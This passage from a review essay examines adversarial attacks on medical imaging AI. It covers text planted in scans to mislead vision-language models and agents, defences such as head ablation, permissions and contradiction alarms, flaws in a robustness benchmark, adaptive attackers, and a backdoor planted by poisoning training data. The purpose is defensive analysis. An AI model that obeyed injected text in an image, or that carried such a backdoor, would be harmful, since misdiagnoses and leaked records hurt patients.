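They switched off heads one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on images with false labels. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a percentage point or more. At most about 10% of the heads stayed off.

In a skin-lesion model based on CLIP, false labels lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and the defence recovered up to 19. It also raised accuracy on unlabelled images in three of four datasets. However, Hufe and colleagues caution that it may work less well in full vision-language models. Many of these also use the encoder's separate output for each part of the image, which the defence doesn't change.

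### Permissions and approval

A hospital can also limit what a misled model can do. An agent that can only save a draft report on the current patient can't send records to a stranger, whatever instructions it reads. Ordinary software has to enforce this limit, because malicious text could override a rule in the model's instructions. Limits also make the agent less useful. Without access to earlier scans, for example, it can't tell whether a nodule has grown. Such limits wouldn't stop a false diagnosis from appearing in the draft, and none of the medical studies above measured how much protection they give.

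Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people double-check critical decisions. This should work better for actions than for diagnoses. A doctor can quickly see that an agent shouldn't email a patient's file to an unknown address, but has to read the scan to check a report of "no lesion".

Zhang and colleagues suggest an automatic alarm for cases where a model's observations contradict its conclusion. When a false overlay on their surgical videos denied any bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL described the colour correctly in 87% of runs but reached the right verdict in only 67%. So in at least 20% of runs it described the colour of blood and still reported no bleeding. An alarm based on colour would have caught those runs, which make up at least 60% of its wrong verdicts. But every clip in this test showed bleeding, so the results don't show how often red tissue would cause a false alarm.

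### Measuring resistance

Hospitals choosing between models would benefit from a reliable measure of resistance. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2025), in *VSF-Med*, propose one for chest X-rays. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and a version of Claude, grade each answer from 0 to 4 on eight weaknesses, including prompt injection, privacy breaches and effect on medical decisions. The total runs from 0 to 32. To compare weaknesses, the framework converts each grade $x$ to

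$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average grade and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Under attack, the average rose by 0.75 standard deviations for Llama-3.2-11B and 0.32 for GPT-4o.

There are several reasons not to rely on these scores yet. The paper gives the correlation between the two judges as above 0.82 for all eight weaknesses in one place, and as between 0.22 and 0.76 in another. It also gives their average disagreement as 3.06 to 6.32 points, although two grades on a scale from 0 to 4 can't differ by more than 4. The largest effect is on how long an attack's influence persists, where the reported correlation is lowest, at 0.22.

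The comparison between models is also doubtful, because Sadanandan and Behzadan chose their text attacks by testing which ones affected Llama-3.2-11B most. That model's poor result may partly reflect this selection. They acknowledge that the judges may be biased and that some cases need human review.

Developers' own figures can look much better, but they may not measure the same thing. No attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. The true attack success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, and the tests involved web pages rather than scans.

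### Attackers who adapt

Detectors for pixel attacks looked excellent until researchers designed attacks to evade them. Most of the defences in this section haven't been tested against such attacks. Clusmann and colleagues didn't redesign their injected text to overcome the ethical reminder or the supervisor, and Paul and colleagues didn't try to hide lettering from their text detector. *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* went a little further by running PGD with the refusal examples in place, but stopped each attack after at most 20 steps.

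Hufe and colleagues argue that an adaptive test of their defence isn't feasible, because an attacker can't compute a gradient for lettering. But an attacker can try different words, sizes and positions and keep whatever works.

Sakib and colleagues tested this kind of trial and error on 100 of their text cases. Attacks aimed at particular steps of their defence succeeded in 3–14% of cases, compared with 19–52% without the defence. When the attacker could see the system's answer and rewrite the passage up to five times, the success rate was 27–35%, compared with 54–84% without the defence. The defence still cut the success rate roughly in half, but left it far above the 4% in the table. The researchers add that an attacker with access to the defence's own models might do better still.

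The more relevant figure depends on whether the attacker gets feedback. An intruder who plants text in one patient's scan may never see the model's answer, but a dishonest dentist learns whether the insurer paid and can reword the text on the next claim.

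## How researchers chose what to test

Researchers mostly tested models against an attacker who has a copy of the model and changes pixels by amounts too small to see. The people known to have cheated insurers with medical images instead reused X-rays or broke teeth, and most intruders in hospital networks steal or lock files.

### What the surveys counted

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023, later extended to 2024) lists 58 papers that attack medical image models. Of these, 46 include a white-box test, and 33 include only white-box tests. Only six fall into its category for attackers who can query the model and learn from its answers. About half use FGSM, PGD or a close variant. X-rays appear in just over half of the papers, retinal photographs in about a third and skin photographs in slightly fewer. Only five papers cover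 ultrasound.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, looked more closely at 16 peer-reviewed studies from 2018 to 2021:

| Choice | Studies out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Used a single collection of chest X-rays | 16 |
| Tested only a two-way diagnosis | 9 |
| Tested only one network design | 9 |
| Included an attacker without full access | 5 |
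| Tested a strong defence | 2 |

Five of the studies used the dataset on which Rajpurkar and colleagues trained CheXNet, and another five used COVID-19 images. Relying on one dataset is risky because how robust a model appears can depend heavily on the dataset, as Ghamizi and colleagues found when they tested seven models on three datasets. In their tests, some models withstood the attacks.

White-box tests, which assume the attacker has the model's internals, are still common. *CoRPA* (2025) calls it very unlikely that a real attacker would have this access to a diagnostic model. Eight months later, *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) tested mainly white-box attacks and acknowledged this as a limitation.

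### Marketed devices, hospital systems and adaptive attackers

Neither survey counts tests on marketed devices. All 16 studies that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed attacked research networks, although companies were already selling chest X-ray software, some of it with FDA clearance. Later studies of vision-language models attacked commercial products such as GPT-5 and Gemini, but these are general chatbots, not medical devices.

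Mirsky and colleagues came closest to testing a whole hospital system. They intercepted scans in a working hospital but tested their forgeries on radiologists separately. No published study seems to have run a full test, which would follow one altered image from the scanner through the archive, any compression and resizing, and the model to a doctor's decision.

The surveys don't count adaptive attacks either, but the list of defence papers in Dong and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of how hard researchers tried to break defences. Only five of about 45 papers from 2021 onwards used AutoAttack, which had been available since 2020 but isn't adaptive. Dong and colleagues call for a shared benchmark with attacks tailored to each defence.

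### How access changes the result

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, worked out what access each kind of attacker would have to a model. Patients and clinicians can normally see only its outputs. A business competitor might know the type of network or have similar data. The only party on their list with full access is the company that runs the model for a hospital, and researchers usually assume this company might pry into patient data but won't tamper with the model. The standard experiment therefore gives the attacker access that belongs mainly to the party researchers least suspect of tampering. Models that anyone can download are an important exception.

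Dong and colleagues' own experiments show how much access matters. They attacked ResNet-18 classifiers in three ways, with a perturbation limit of 1/255. The white-box attacker used PGD. The query attacker tried random changes and kept those that moved the model's probabilities toward a wrong classification. The third attacker used PGD to make adversarial images on a different network, MobileNetV2, without querying the target. The table shows the target's accuracy.

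| Classifier | No attack | White-box | Query | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retina, two classes | 71.3% | 21.3% | 13.3% | 47.5% |
| Retina, four classes | 50.0% | 12.5% | 9.6% | 41.3% |
| Skin, two classes | 64.9% | 38.4% | 45.1% | 59.1% |
| Skin, three classes | 60.0% | 8.9% | 19.3% | 58.5% |

On the three-class skin task, a white-box study would report a disaster and a transfer study would report almost nothing. But the query attacker did nearly as well as the white-box attacker on skin images and better on retinal ones. White-box results are therefore a reasonable guide to what someone could do who can submit an image many times and read the model's probabilities. They are a poor guide to what an outsider could do without that feedback. (All four classifiers were too inaccurate for a clinic even before the attack.)

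Chang and colleagues ran some attacks with more realistic limits. In one, an attacker who knew nothing about the model or its original data corrupted 30% of the training data for a program that outlines the liver on CT scans. The program's Dice score fell by only five points, to 86%. The attacker corrupted labels at random, so a cleverer attack might have done more damage. Another attack with limited knowledge was more successful, planting a backdoor in a model that reads heart recordings by poisoning 5% of its training data. The backdoor worked about 98% of the time.

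### Why the same experiment spread

None of these surveys asked researchers why they chose their experiments, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

Researchers used free data and ready-made methods. All four image collections in Dong and colleagues' benchmark are public, and the team found that most medical work took its attacks and defences from research on ordinary photographs. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* describes examples in which one group applied FGSM to mammograms, another applied it to COVID-19 scans, and a third applied FGSM and PGD to skin photographs. Chang and colleagues suggest that a lack of suitable data explains why nobody had published poisoning attacks on some other kinds of medical AI, such as software that assigns billing codes. Their inference is consistent with the idea that researchers choose targets for which data is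 available.

Some evidence also supports a third reason, that gradient attacks work. According to *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, an earlier survey concluded that researchers use these attacks so often because they are the most effective, and that most new attacks are compared with them. Researchers therefore keep repeating the old experiment, since anyone proposing a new attack has to run FGSM and PGD too.

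Speed is a weaker explanation. When Dong and colleagues timed attacks on retinal photographs, PGD took 23 seconds and the query attack took about nine minutes, a wait that would deter few researchers.

I infer that clear numbers and easy novelty appealed to researchers. A fall in accuracy from 95% to zero is simple to report, and applying a known attack to a new type of scan is new enough for a paper. A study of a hospital's whole imaging system would need permission, engineers and probably legal help, and it might find that the attack had little effect.

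Chang and colleagues point out that TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting medical prediction models, and CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting trials of medical AI, don't require any security analysis. It is unknown whether such a requirement would have changed what researchers tested.

### The objection from outside medicine

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on adversarial examples presented tiny changes as a security problem without showing that any real attacker would have to keep changes tiny. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. The group, which included Ian Goodfellow, a co-inventor of FGSM, accepted small changes as a subject for basic research, but wanted papers that claimed to improve security to describe a plausible attacker and the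 limits that attacker would face.

Medical attackers have at least one plausible reason to keep their changes to an image invisible. In Finlayson and colleagues' scenario, a dermatologist has to do so if the insurer checks both the patient's identity and signs of editing. But this justifies limiting tests to invisible changes only where such checks exist, and most of the medical experiments don't depend on any such scenario.

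In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined what attackers do in practice. NIST took its example of phishers who cropped, masked and blurred images from this study. The researchers argue that real attackers prefer tricks that take little effort, and that they face a whole system, of which the model is only one part.

This is good evidence that attackers don't need gradients, but weaker evidence that they never use them. A phishing detector had marked the samples as uncertain, so they would not include an attack that made it confidently wrong. Phishers also make many attempts that are each worth little, whereas someone who wanted to alter one patient's diagnosis might put in more effort.

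### Attacks as a diagnostic tool

Researchers can reply that a worst-case test is useful even if nobody ever attacks. Ghamizi and colleagues criticise the reliance on white-box tests but still consider them relevant for understanding a network's internals. Dong and colleagues describe a theory that supports this view. According to it, adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the correct label in the training data but that people don't use. If the theory is right, a model that fails under PGD relies on such patterns and might also fail when they change without an attack.

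Models also fail without being attacked. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) cites a skin cancer classifier approved in Europe as a medical device. It had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks with melanoma, which raised its false alarm rate by 40% in an outside test. The paper also cites a pneumonia classifier that exploited differences between hospitals in how common the disease was.

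PGD probably wouldn't have revealed either problem. An attack that can change each pixel by only one brightness level can't draw an ink mark, and nobody can tell from the noise it produces what the model has learned. PGD can show that a model is fragile, but not why. The researchers who found the ink problem had also tested a marketed product, which the attack studies rarely did.

Makino and colleagues tested a more informative change by blurring mammograms, which removes fine detail and leaves larger shapes. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams and judged whether each breast contained a cancer. Each radiologist saw each exam once, at one of nine randomly assigned levels from unaltered to heavily blurred. Five networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, read every exam at all nine levels. The team repeated the work with a second network design and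 reached the same conclusions.

Because each radiologist saw only one version of each exam, the team used a statistical model to separate the effect of the blur from everything else:

$$P(\text{cancer reported}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\big)$$

Here $b_g$ is the baseline for lesion type $g$, $\mu_n$ reflects how suspicious case $n$ looks, and $\nu_{r,g}$ is reader $r$'s tendency to report that type of lesion. The term of interest is $\gamma_{s,g}$, the effect of blur level $s$ on lesions of type $g$. If it is negative, blurring makes readers less likely to report a cancer.

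For microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can indicate cancer, blurring made both the radiologists and the networks worse, as expected for such fine detail. For soft tissue lesions such as masses, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less accurate. The difference disappeared when the team combined the two lesion types, so a study reporting only an overall figure would have missed it.

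The team then asked seven radiologists to mark up to three suspicious areas per image in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these areas harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. Makino and colleagues concluded that the networks relied on fine detail that radiologists ignore, mostly outside the areas they find suspicious.

Makino and colleagues attribute most of the original drop in performance to the networks never having seen blurred images. New networks trained on blurred images could tell soft tissue cancers from other cases about as well as the original networks could on sharp images, so the fine detail was unnecessary. A network can perform worse on unfamiliar images even if it never used the missing detail to find cancer. The study also included only 30 cases of malignant soft tissue lesions. It is good evidence that the networks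 and the radiologists respond to different things, but it doesn't show that the networks were using a false clue.

Either way, the study supports deliberately altering images to learn about a model, which it did without gradients. Blurring was informative because the team knew exactly what it removed. This is a reason to test models with changes people understand, but only a weak reason to run PGD on another public dataset.

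### New scanners and new hospitals

The most direct evidence suggests that training models against attacks doesn't help them in new hospitals. On unaltered slides from other hospitals, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' adversarially trained models did slightly worse than their ordinary ones. If attacks expose the same weakness that makes models fail in new hospitals, this training should have helped.

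Dong and colleagues present a more hopeful result. They took a version of CLIP pretrained on radiology images, adversarially trained it on one collection of chest X-rays and tested it on three others. These are the AUCs for the best of three training methods:

| Test collection | No attack | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChestX-ray14 | 70.2% | 54.1% |
| CheXpert | 86.6% | 69.4% |
| PadChest | 62.7% | 50.5% |

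They concluded that the robustness "generalizes effectively" to other collections. That overstates the result, because under attack the model did no better than chance on PadChest and little better on ChestX-ray14. The test also measured only whether protection against attacks carries over to images from elsewhere. To learn whether adversarial training helps a model handle images from a new hospital, they would have had to compare it with an ordinary model on the unaltered images, and they don't report that comparison.

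In another experiment, Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 raised a chest X-ray classifier's AUC on unaltered images from 71.0% to 73.6%. They think the small changes to the images acted as extra training data. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images. And when the task was to sort retinal photographs into two classes, standard adversarial training lowered accuracy from 71% to 59%.

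Training against realistic changes looks more promising. MRI scanners often make one side of an image slightly brighter than the other. Dong and colleagues describe a method that uses PGD to find the smooth brightness variation of this kind that most disrupts a model, then trains the model on the altered scans. The method uses the same mathematics as an ordinary PGD attack but applies it to a change that scanners really make. It improved the outlining of structures in MRI scans, including when the test patients came from a different population.
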